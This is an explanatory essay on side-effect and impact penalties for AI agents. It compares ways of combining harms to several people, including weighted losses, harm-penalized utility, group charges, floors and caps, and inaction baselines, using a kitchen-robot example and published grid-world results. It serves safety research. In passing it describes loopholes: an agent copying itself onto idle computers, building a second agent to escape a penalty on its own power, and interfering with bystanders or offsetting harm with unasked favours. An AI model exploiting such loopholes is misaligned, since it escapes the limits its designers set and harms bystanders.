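One rule can use both. A designer can give losses more weight when they fall on badly-off people, subtract harm from total welfare, add a penalty when one group bears too much of the harm, or set limits the agent must not cross. Suppose the designer of Ana and Ben's kitchen robot wants it to leave people alone when it can, but to favour Ben when it can't. The robot should then prefer doing nothing to option C, and A to B. All four designs can produce these preferences, though two need adjusting first.

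### Weighting losses by baseline

With a level-weighted loss, the robot multiplies each person's clipped loss by a weight w that is larger for people with lower baselines, and minimises the total:

Σ w(b_i)·max(0, b_i − v_i)

The simplest weight is 1/b_i, which turns each loss into a fraction of what the person had.

| Option | Ana's weighted loss | Ben's weighted loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
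| D (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The robot would take up to 3.33 points from Ana to save Ben one point, the same limit as under the Nash product. The two rules agree whenever each action harms only one person and helps nobody, because multiplying together the fractions that people keep then gives one minus the fraction that the harmed person loses.

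Clipping matters more once the losses are weighted. If Ben's gain under option C were multiplied by his weight and subtracted from the losses, C's total would fall to 0.27, and the robot would prefer C to A and B. With the steeper weight 1/b_i², C's total would be −0.05, and the robot would prefer C even to doing nothing.

Existing penalties need little change to work this way. Alamdari and colleagues' formula adds up people's expected values, each multiplied by that person's caring coefficient. A designer could set each coefficient to 1/b_i and replace the values with clipped losses.

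The designer could also minimise the largest weighted loss instead of the total, but this does little to answer Parfit's objection about starting points. In the adapted version of his case, Jack would lose 35 of his 70 years and each of the million others would lose 5 of their 35, so the rule still protects Jack unless the weight at 35 is more than seven times the weight at 70. Adding up the weighted losses protects the million by a wide margin.

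The main weakness of the level-weighted loss is that its weights depend on people's starting levels and don't change as the robot takes more from them. In the earlier five-task case, Ana starts at 10 and Ben at 6, and each task takes either 1.5 points from Ana or 1 from Ben. With a fixed baseline, a task adds 0.15 to the total if it takes from Ana and 0.167 if it takes from Ben. The robot therefore takes from Ana all five times, which leaves her at 2.5 and Ben at 6.

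One remedy is to measure losses on a curved scale, for example as log b_i − log v_i, so that each further point taken from Ana counts for more than the last. Ana then pays three times and Ben twice, and they end at 5.5 and 4. Resetting the baseline after each task gives the same split, because the weights then follow people's current levels. (Under max-loss, the same reset made Ben pay every time.)

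The weight 1/b_i also works only if the values are measured from a true zero. If all of Ben's figures should be 10 higher, B's score drops to 0.08 and the robot switches to B. In the simulated kitchen, where the cooks' values are negative, the weights would be negative and the robot would earn reward for doing harm. A designer who doesn't trust the zero could instead use a weight of 4 for people known to be badly off and 1 for everyone else. A would then score 3 and B would score 4.

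### Subtracting harm from welfare

Richens and colleagues propose a different combination in *Counterfactual Harm*, which they call harm-penalized utility:

V = U − λh

U is a person's expected welfare, h is their expected clipped loss compared with a default action, and λ is the "harm aversion". U already counts benefits and harms equally, so subtracting λh makes each unit of harm count 1 + λ times as much as a unit of benefit.

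If we add this up over Ana and Ben, λ determines when the robot may harm one of them to help the other. Option F, which raised Ana from 10 to 14 and lowered Ben from 3 to 1, has a benefit of 4 and a harm of 2. The robot prefers it to doing nothing only if λ is below 1.

But changing λ doesn't help Ben when the robot has to choose between A and B. Nobody gains from either option, so U falls by the amount of harm, and the robot picks B at any positive λ. To favour Ben, the designer has to put the priority into U. The designer could, for example, score each option by the lowest level minus λ times the largest clipped loss, which combines maximin with max-loss. With λ at ¼, the scores are 3 for D, 2.5 for C, 2.25 for A and 1.75 for B and E. Doing nothing beats C if λ is above ⅙, and A beats B if λ is below ½, so the designer gets both results only when λ is between ⅙ and ½.

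Richens and colleagues tried their rule on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model of how symptoms respond to the dose, fitted to data from a meta-analysis of randomised trials:

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

where y is the reduction in symptom severity, a is the dose in milligrams a day, and f is a smooth curve. The two θ's vary from patient to patient, and ε is noise. The patient's welfare is y and the default is a dose of zero. A patient's noise is the same with or without the drug, so it cancels out of the comparison. The drug harms the patients whose θ's make their symptoms worse at that dose than at zero.

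Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. The average benefit barely changes near its peak, but expected harm rises steeply there. Compared with the dose that has the largest average effect, one lower dose halved expected harm and reduced the effect by only 0.2%. An even lower dose cut harm by 90% and the effect by 2%.

This is a very good trade, but the harm was already small. With λ at 100, the expected harm at the chosen dose can't have been more than 1% of the expected benefit, because otherwise a dose of zero would have scored higher. As with the two treatments, a trial alone can't confirm the harm figures.

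Another of the paper's examples shows how large λ may need to be. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone. An agent that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. An agent that penalizes the variance of the return never makes the clever trade, and cancels the investment if its penalty is large enough, because it penalizes the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them.

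A harm-averse agent never reduces Alice's expected return. But multiplying by 20 raises that return by $1,900 and has an expected harm of about $158, so the agent makes the clever trade instead only if λ is above about 12. If a designer picked a λ of 2 or 3 because it sounded cautious, the agent would still multiply by 20.

Building an aversion to harm into a score for outcomes, without asking what would otherwise have happened, would be simpler but unreliable. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such score will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do less harm and be at least as good on average. For instance, penalizing variance also leads to lower doses of aripiprazole in the original model. But if untreated patients' symptoms became much more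 variable, and the drug steadied them, the same penalty would favour a dose with more harm and less average benefit. Harm-penalized utility never makes this mistake if λ is positive and the agent has the right causal model.

### Charging extra when a group is hit

Beckers and colleagues object that this approach simply adds up the harm to different people. They compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One policy harms people picked by chance, while the other harms only people from one identifiable group, such as poor African Americans. They argue that we would feel very differently about the two policies.

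Their collective model adds a fixed charge to the total harm:

Σ h_i + c, if some listed group's average harm exceeds the overall average by more than m

and just Σ h_i otherwise. Suppose the group in their example has 5,000 members, the charge c is 500 and the margin m is 0.1. If the group bears all the harm, its average is 0.2, compared with 0.01 overall, so the policy scores 1,500. The policy that spreads the harm at random scores 1,000.

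They begin with a case in which adding up harms gives a different answer from adding up welfare. Billy, who is healthy, is walking past a hospital where five patients will die unless each gets a different organ. Taking Billy's organs would kill him and save all five. If a life counts as 1 and death as 0, the sum of welfare is 5 if the hospital kills Billy and 1 if it doesn't. But if the default is for everyone to continue in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so the hospital should leave him alone.

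This depends heavily on the default. Their definition also counts the alternative of taking Billy's organs, so leaving him alone harms each patient by the default utility we assign them. If that default is zero, because their illness is going to kill them, there is no harm. If it is the welfare of a cured patient, as it was for the two treatments, the harms add up to 5 and the hospital should kill Billy.

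The group charge can still save him. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating Billy as a group of one, whose harm would be 1 compared with an average of ⅙ over the six people. With a margin of 0.5, killing him scores 1 + c. Leaving him alone brings no charge, because each patient's harm is 1 and the average is ⅚. Billy is safe as long as c is more than 4. (An inaction baseline gives the same answer without a charge, because the patients would have died anyway.)

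In the kitchen, listing Ana and Ben as separate groups doesn't help Ben. The charge applies to both A and B, so it cancels out, and B still has the lower total. Beckers and colleagues accept that their rule reverts to comparing sums when every policy harms some listed group. To favour Ben, the designer has to list only people with low baselines. With only Ben listed, a margin of 0.4 and a charge of 3, A scores 3 and B scores 4, so the rule prefers A.

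The charge can also make the robot harm more people. Under option B, Ben loses 1 and the average loss is 0.5, so the charge applies. Under option E, Ana also loses 1. Ben's loss then equals the average, so the charge doesn't apply, and E scores 2. The robot therefore ranks E above B, although E is worse for Ana and no better for Ben. A designer can prevent this by comparing the group's average harm with a fixed limit instead of the overall average.

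Beckers and colleagues also let the designer adjust the probabilities before adding up expected harms. They imagine a car maker choosing whether its cars will drive at the speed limit, which kills the driver on one trip in a million, or 20% slower, which halves the risk. Most drivers want the faster car even when they know these figures, and rounding tiny probabilities down to zero leads to the same choice. Such rounding may describe how people treat their own risks, but it is unsafe for an agent that affects many others. Over a billion trips, it would ignore about 1,000 deaths in the faster cars and 500 in the slower ones.

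### Floors and caps

The designer can instead forbid some outcomes and let the agent choose freely among the rest. A floor requires v_i ≥ f for everybody. A cap on losses requires b_i − v_i ≤ k, which is the same as giving each person a floor of b_i − k.

In the kitchen, a floor of 3 rules out B and E, and a cap of 2 rules out A and C. If the designer uses both, only doing nothing is left. A more useful limit combines them in a single floor:

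v_i ≥ min(f, b_i)

Nobody may fall below f, and nobody who starts below f may fall any further. With f at 5, Ana's floor is 5 and Ben's is 3. The rule allows doing nothing and A. It forbids B and E because they lower Ben, and C because it leaves Ana at 4.

A limit doesn't rank the actions it allows. With these floors, the robot could take 5 points from Ana to finish its task a second sooner. It would also have to take those 5 points if that were the only way to save Ben a hundredth of a point. Adding a loss penalty to the floors fixes the first problem but not the second.

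### Harm bounds on a shared model

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply floors to an AI model whose decisions affect many people. The model makes a series of choices between two options, such as two patients who need a kidney. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare relative to choosing at random. If Ana prefers the first option by 4 points and the model picks it with probability q, her welfare from that choice is 4(q − ½). They then average her welfare over all the choices the model is likely to face, and a negative average means she would do better with a coin toss. The welfare levels they use are therefore already changes from a baseline, with gains counted in full.

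The designer maximises a weighted average of people's welfare, Σ w_n·U_n, while keeping each person's welfare U_n at or above a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting model also maximises

Σ (w_n + η_n)·U_n

where η_n is extra weight for person n. It is zero for anyone who ends up above their floor, so only people who need the protection gain influence over the model.

Suppose there is only one choice, Ana prefers the first option by 4 and Ben prefers the second by 2, and each has a weight of ½. Without floors, the model always picks Ana's option. Her welfare is 2, Ben's is −1, and the average is 0.5. If Ben's floor is −0.5, the model picks Ana's option only 75% of the time. Her welfare falls to 1, Ben's rises to −0.5, and the average falls to 0.25. The floor raises Ben's effective weight from ½ to 1.

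The extra weight is also how much the average falls per unit increase in the floor. Ben's η is ½, so raising his floor by another 0.1 would lower the average by 0.05. They prove that this rate never decreases as a floor rises.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's real choices in four areas: kidney allocation, the distribution of rescued food, trolley problems, and responses from language models. They report the effect of the floors for the language-model responses, with 2,387 annotators. Some annotators did worse than a coin toss both when the model maximised average welfare and when it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model on people's ratings. The floors kept everyone above the chosen minimum. Average welfare fell, and fell further as the floors got tighter, but they don't report the drop as a percentage.

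They do give percentages for another safeguard, random dictatorship, which settles each choice as a randomly selected person would, so nobody has a reason to misreport their preferences. The table shows how much of the highest possible average welfare random dictatorship loses. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides of a choice.

| Area | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
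|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

These results are for a different safeguard, not floors, and even that safeguard left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. But floors probably follow a similar pattern, because they have no downside when everyone agrees. In the kidney and food data, people mostly disagreed about how much a feature should count, not whether it should count for or against.

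For the language-model responses, a few people whose floors were binding accounted for most of the burden, and leaving any of them out would have made everyone else better off. Identifying exactly who they are is harder. When Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated annotators' effects on one another from each of two random halves of the data, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

A floor of zero ensures only that nobody does worse than with a coin toss, and nobody would otherwise have used a model that answers at random. The designer could instead limit each person's loss to a small fraction of the most they could have gained. This needs no common unit, because multiplying all of someone's figures by ten also multiplies their floor by ten, so nobody can get a stricter floor by exaggerating how much they care. If the designer sets the highest floor that everyone can meet at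 once, the result is maximin with average welfare as the tie-break.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a cap on individual losses that rises with the gain in average welfare. A person may lose up to γ/(1 − γ) times that gain, measured from a reference outcome such as the status quo. If γ is zero, nobody may lose anything. In option F, Ben loses 2 and average welfare rises by 1, so the robot may choose F only if γ is at least ⅔.

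### Who sets the numbers?

| Design | What somebody has to set | If every available action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Level-weighted loss | The baselines, the zero, and how quickly the weights fall | The agent picks the smallest weighted loss |
| Harm-penalized utility | The default action and λ | The agent weighs the harm against the benefit |
| Group charge | The default utilities, the list of groups, the charge and the margin | If every action brings the charge, the agent picks the smallest total harm |
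| Floors and caps | A limit for each person | There may be no permitted action |

Who should set λ depends on who bears the harm. A patient taking aripiprazole gets both the benefit and the harm, so it makes sense for the patient to decide how to weigh one against the other. A robot's owner gains from a finished task while bystanders bear the losses, so an owner who set λ alone would have a reason to set it low.

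Weights that depend only on a person's baseline are easier to agree on in advance, because the same curve applies to everyone. Group lists are more contentious, because anyone left off gets no extra protection. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be. They add that standard training methods already concentrate power in a similar way, but less openly, because the choice of raters determines whose preferences count.

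### When no action is within the limits

Unlike floors and caps, the first three designs always rank the available actions, even when all of them are bad. The result about extra weights holds only if some model meets every floor at once.

Measuring the limits from inaction avoids most of this difficulty, because doing nothing then satisfies any cap on losses and any floor of the form min(f, b_i). But doing nothing can violate an absolute floor. If Ben starts at 3 and the floor is 4, only option C satisfies the floor, and the robot has to take 6 points from Ana.

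The designer also has to decide how limits apply to uncertain outcomes. Almost every action has a tiny chance of doing serious harm, so a limit on every possible outcome would forbid nearly everything. A limit on expected loss is workable, but a limit of 1 would allow a 1% chance of losing 100.

Sometimes doing nothing isn't an option, as with a car that is already moving, and the agent needs a fallback. One option is to keep the largest breach of the cap as small as possible. Suppose the robot must choose between A and B, and each person's loss is capped at half a point. A exceeds the cap by 2.5 points and B by 0.5, so the robot picks B. With the same cap for everyone, this fallback is the max-loss rule, and Ben loses his priority. If the cap is instead 10% of each person's baseline, the robot picks A, because A takes 30% of Ana's welfare while B takes 33% of Ben's.

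## Which choice suits an agent meant to have low impact?

Clipped losses suit a low-impact agent best, provided the designer measures them against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent without a task then has no reason to meddle in people's lives, whereas a penalty based on levels nearly always gives it one. Levels make more sense for an agent meant to improve people's lives.

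### What low impact is for

Naiff and Goel introduce the aim of low impact with a problem from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI has to place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. The requirement to do nothing else matters most, because an AI that could copy a strawberry cell by cell could also do a great deal of damage.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave a low-impact agent the utility function U = u − μR. The term u rewards the task, R measures how much the world differs from one in which the AI was never successfully turned on, and μ plays the same role as β. One version of R tracks billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange, in the hope that no AI could seize power without disturbing some of them.

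This R counts welcome changes as well as harmful ones. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser that could deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein get round this by using two AIs, each of which works out one of the laser's two coordinates and cares only about worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI expects to change nothing, but together they save the Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein say that we really want low *negative* impact, but that negative impact is hard to define in advance.

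Penalizing clipped losses, which count harm to bystanders but give no credit for benefits, is an attempt to keep an AI's impact low. An AI with this penalty can deflect an asteroid if somebody gives it the task, because nobody ends up worse off, but the penalty gives it no reason to look for asteroids to deflect.

The AI does have to know which changes people would welcome. Naiff and Goel think people agree more about how large a change is than about whether it is good. They point out that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act. They suggest giving each act the highest impact score that any person would give it. This is close to the max-loss rule, but it also counts improvements.

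### Five tests

A low-impact agent should do its task and otherwise leave people much as they would have been. Five questions help to show whether a rule produces such an agent:

1. Without a task, is doing nothing the robot's best option?
2. Does the robot earn anything by improving people's lives unasked?
3. Does it gain by stopping changes that other people make?
4. Would it swap two people's levels for a trivial extra reward?
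5. Does more power always bring it more reward?

The answer should be yes to the first and no to the others. Losses in the table are relative to inaction, and the robot has a task only in the fourth test.

| Rule | 1. Inaction best? | 2. Credit for favours? | 3. Stops others? | 4. Swaps freely? | 5. More power, more reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of levels | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
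| Lowest level | No | For the worst-off | If it raises the lowest level | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of unclipped losses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Largest unclipped loss | Not if it can help everybody | Only if everybody gains | Only if everybody gains | No | Yes |
| Sum of clipped losses, or the largest | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Level-weighted loss | Yes | No | No | No | No |

In the third test, the housemate is about to eat Ana's lunch. Suppose this would lower Ana's level by 2 points and raise the housemate's by 1. Hiding the lunch raises the total level by 1, so a robot that maximises the total will hide it. With clipped losses, the robot is penalised for the housemate's loss of 1 and gets no credit for Ana's gain.

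The fifth test depends on whether the score has a ceiling. A robot that maximises levels can use extra money or computing power to raise them further. A robot with a clipped-loss penalty can't reduce the penalty below zero, and it is already at zero if it harms nobody. Armstrong and Levinstein also want to cap the task reward at a level the AI can fairly easily approach. With both limits, a robot that finishes its task harmlessly has little left to gain except more certainty that it has succeeded.

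Removing the robot's reason to seek power doesn't give it a reason to avoid power. For example, it could copy itself onto a thousand idle computers without making any bystander worse off. In the comments on Vika's post about baselines, Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, wrote that avoiding side effects is a lost cause for a superhuman agent unless we first stop catastrophic power-seeking. A powerful agent may therefore also need a penalty on its own power.

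Naiff and Goel explain that an agent can get round that kind of penalty, which limits its own abilities, by building a second agent whose abilities don't count as its own. A penalty on bystanders' losses doesn't have this loophole, because Ana's level falls by the same amount whichever machine uses up her milk.

The last two rows of the table are identical because none of the tests forces the robot to harm somebody. The level weights matter only when the robot has to choose whom to harm, as with options A and B.

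### Why doing nothing comes out best

Clipped losses pass the first test. Bystander i's clipped loss, L_i = max(0, b_i − v_i), can't be negative, so neither the largest loss nor the sum of the losses, with or without positive weights, can be negative. If the baseline is the result of doing nothing, and the robot does nothing, then v_i = b_i for everybody and the penalty is zero, so no other action can have a lower penalty.

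Other actions can score equally well, though. An idle robot with this penalty is indifferent between standing still and switching on Ben's oven, as long as nobody loses. A small extra penalty for each action breaks the tie in favour of standing still.

Under a rule on levels, doing nothing is best only if no other state the robot could reach scores higher, which is rarely true. Acting scores higher than doing nothing under the sum whenever the robot can give some people more than it takes from others, as in option F, and under maximin whenever it can raise the lowest level, as in option C.

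The first test also predicts what happens when a cautious designer increases β, because the task then counts for less and the robot behaves more like one without a task. With clipped losses, the robot eventually becomes harmless, provided its estimates are right and it is free to do nothing. With levels, it neglects its task to change other people's lives.

Reducing β again can be dangerous even with clipped losses. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that as β falls, an AI may go straight from doing nothing to doing something harmful. For example, a slow method might earn 1 point of task reward and cause a bystander a loss of 0.2, while a fast method earns 30 and causes a loss of 5. The robot does nothing when β is above 6 and uses the fast method when β is below 6, so it never chooses the slow one. If the designer limits the task reward so that the fast method earns only 1.2, the robot chooses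 the slow method whenever β is between about 0.04 and 5.

Krakovna and colleagues turned the first test into a definition in their work on future tasks. An extra reward creates an "interference incentive" if some policy scores higher than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero.

Their smallest example has two states, which we can think of as a dish of sushi before and after somebody eats it. If the agent does nothing, somebody eats the sushi, and this can't be undone. While the sushi is uneaten, the agent can still do later tasks that need either state, so a reward for being able to do future tasks encourages it to prevent the eating. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent interferes unless tasks that need the empty dish are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the full one.

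Krakovna and colleagues proved that, with the baseline added, no policy can beat the baseline policy in a deterministic world. As with clipped losses, this is because the agent's credit for each future task is the smaller of the baseline's value and one other, so it can never exceed the baseline's.

Chance events complicate this. In another of their examples, a person who walks into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Say the vase is worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot simulates the baseline and the real outcome separately, there is a 9% chance that the vase survives in the baseline but breaks in the real outcome. Doing nothing then has an expected clipped loss of 0.09. The robot can reduce this to zero by guarding the vase, so it gets in the person's way.

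Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the two outcomes under the same chance events, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation. Averaging before clipping also solves this example, because the owner's expected level is 0.9 in both cases. However, it can hide harms to some people.

### The sushi experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested their rewards in small grid worlds. In one, called Sushi, a conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a person eats it at the end of the belt. The agent can go directly to its goal, or take a longer route and remove the dish.

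The other worlds test for side effects. In Vase, the shortest path goes through a vase. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the quickest push leaves the box stuck in a corner. In the two Coins worlds, the agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes into places where it can't retrieve them.

The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. The agent receives the reversibility reward for being able to return to its starting state. The approximate versions use a neural network to estimate the value of future tasks.

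| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Coins, 2 boxes | Coins, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

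In Sushi, the exact agent without a baseline went out of its way to take the dish, while the one with a baseline left it alone. The baseline made no difference in the other worlds, presumably because only the agent changes anything there.

The reversibility penalty passed in Sushi only because the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so no action could reduce the penalty. It failed in Box and Coins because those tasks require an irreversible action, after which further damage adds no penalty.

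The approximate agents were less reliable. In the largest world, where the exact method ran out of memory, they still caused about one side effect per episode.

All these rewards concern the agent's own future tasks. The agent took the sushi because it might need the dish later, and its reward didn't include the diner's welfare. The experiments are good evidence that a baseline removes one kind of interference, but they didn't test any rule for combining several people's welfare.

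Alamdari and colleagues' doll example compared such rules, including a formula with a baseline. But nobody else moved the doll before the learning agent had finished, so the example couldn't reveal interference with other people's actions. The paper's negative-change formula also uses the starting state as its baseline, which gives an agent a reason to hide Ana's lunch from the housemate.

Yang and colleagues studied bystanders who act at the same time as the AI assistant. In some layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Yang and colleagues point out that reachability penalties can miss harm like this, because other agents may still be able to bring about a state that the bystander no longer can.

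### When the agent ought to help

An agent that harms nobody may be a poor one if it ignores suffering it could easily prevent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that the baseline in side-effect research is a reference point for measuring impact, not for judging performance. For example, a robot that never moves gets a perfect impact score even though it is useless.

Experiments by Tong and colleagues show that a side-effect penalty can leave a bystander worse off. In one layout, a person was trapped in a vat on the agent's shortest route. With only the task reward, the agent smashed the vat and freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. A clipped penalty for side effects reduced this to 0.3%, and adding the unclipped term for the person's welfare raised it to 99.8%.

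The clipped penalty in that experiment measured only damage to the agent's own prospects. Adding the person's clipped loss wouldn't have helped, because the person would also have stayed in the vat if the agent had done nothing.

Yang and colleagues found a similar case in which a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could move any box, but it never freed the bystander because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. They count this as disempowerment because they compare the assistant with one that acts at random, which sometimes moves the box. If they compared it with an idle assistant instead, the bystander would have lost nothing.

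In their 2024 paper, Alamdari and colleagues think an agent should do more than avoid harm. They think it should pursue its own goals in a way that helps maximise everyone's collective welfare, and should protect other people's ability to pursue theirs. Levels fit this aim because a person's welfare matters equally whether or not the agent was responsible for it.

They also offer a version based on what people can do. It uses a list of "options", which are skills or tasks that somebody might attempt next, and specifies the states from which each can begin. The agent earns α₂ multiplied by the probability that the next option can start from the state the agent leaves behind. They describe α₂ as a budget for how much reward the agent will give up to make an option possible. This version has no baseline, so the agent earns as much for making an option newly possible as for keeping one possible.

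Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also favour an agent that actively helps. They suggest that softly maximising a suitable measure of people's power may be safer than maximising utility directly. Such an agent would fail the first test whenever it could increase that measure, but its designers want it to act in those cases.

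The main argument against giving this aim to every agent is that the agent may be wrong about what helps. Naiff and Goel mention an AI that could restrain somebody it thinks might commit a crime. Suppose the suspect would lose 5 points if restrained, and the AI sees a 30% chance of a crime that would make a victim lose 20. Under the sum of levels, the AI restrains the suspect because it expects to prevent a loss of 6 points. If the real chance is 10%, restraint prevents an expected loss of only 2 points, which is less than the suspect loses. With clipped losses, the AI leaves the suspect alone at either probability, which is a mistake if the 30% estimate is right.

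A designer who expects good estimates and has the authority to make such trades could reasonably choose levels. A cleaning robot's designer usually has neither. The robot's owner can still add rescue as an extra task, for instance by giving the robot credit for raising anyone below a set minimum up to that minimum, while still penalizing it for everyone's clipped losses. With a minimum of 4, option C would earn a credit of 1 for Ben's gain and a penalty of 6 for Ana's loss, so the robot would leave them both alone. It could still smash a vat to save a child if the credit outweighed the penalty for the owner's loss.

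### Undoing harm, and paying for it

Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which an agent should offset its own action. The agent opens the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Closing the door is good offsetting because an open door isn't part of the task, whereas putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt is bad because it undoes the task. With clipped losses and an inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to close the door, since the vase's owner would otherwise be worse off than if the agent had stayed at home.

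The same penalty also lets the robot make up for harm with an unrelated favour. Say the robot's task makes Ana lose 2 points. If the robot then hides her lunch from the housemate, she gets the 2 points back and the housemate loses 1. The total clipped loss and the largest single loss both fall from 2 to 1. A robot that leaves the housemate alone when it has no task may therefore interfere with the housemate once it has harmed Ana.

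A designer could prevent this by clipping each kind of loss separately, much as relative reachability does for each state. A saved lunch then couldn't offset spilt milk. But someone would have to decide which losses count as separate kinds, and the robot would get no credit for compensation that Ana would be glad to accept.

A fixed inaction baseline also lets the robot take back benefits it provided. If Ben's baseline is 3 and an early job happens to raise him to 5, a later job can return him to 3 without any clipped loss, although he may have come to rely on the extra 2 points. A running total of the losses from each job would record the loss of 2.

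### Small losses from many agents

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. Suppose five robots each do one of the five tasks from the earlier example. Under max-loss, every robot takes from Ben, just as a single robot does when its baseline resets. A running total prevents this only if the robots share it.

Level-weighted losses work better here, provided each robot bases its weights on people's levels when it arrives. The robots don't need information about who caused the earlier losses, because Ben's current level already reflects them.

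Some harms occur only when enough robots act. Ten robots might share a building's hot water with Ben, who has a cold shower and loses 4 points if six or more of them use it. If all ten use it, each robot's own clipped loss is zero, because the other nine would have emptied the tank anyway.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, though they call this a patch for one particular problem. It might stop the AIs from exploiting one another's actions, but it doesn't help Ben, because a robot that ignored the other nine would count its water use as harmless.

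If the baseline were a building without robots, each robot would have a loss of 4. But a single robot that held back would have the same loss, so it would have no reason to hold back. The designer needs to choose one policy for all ten robots and compare its combined effect with having no robots. A policy that lets at most five of them use the water at once would then have no penalty.
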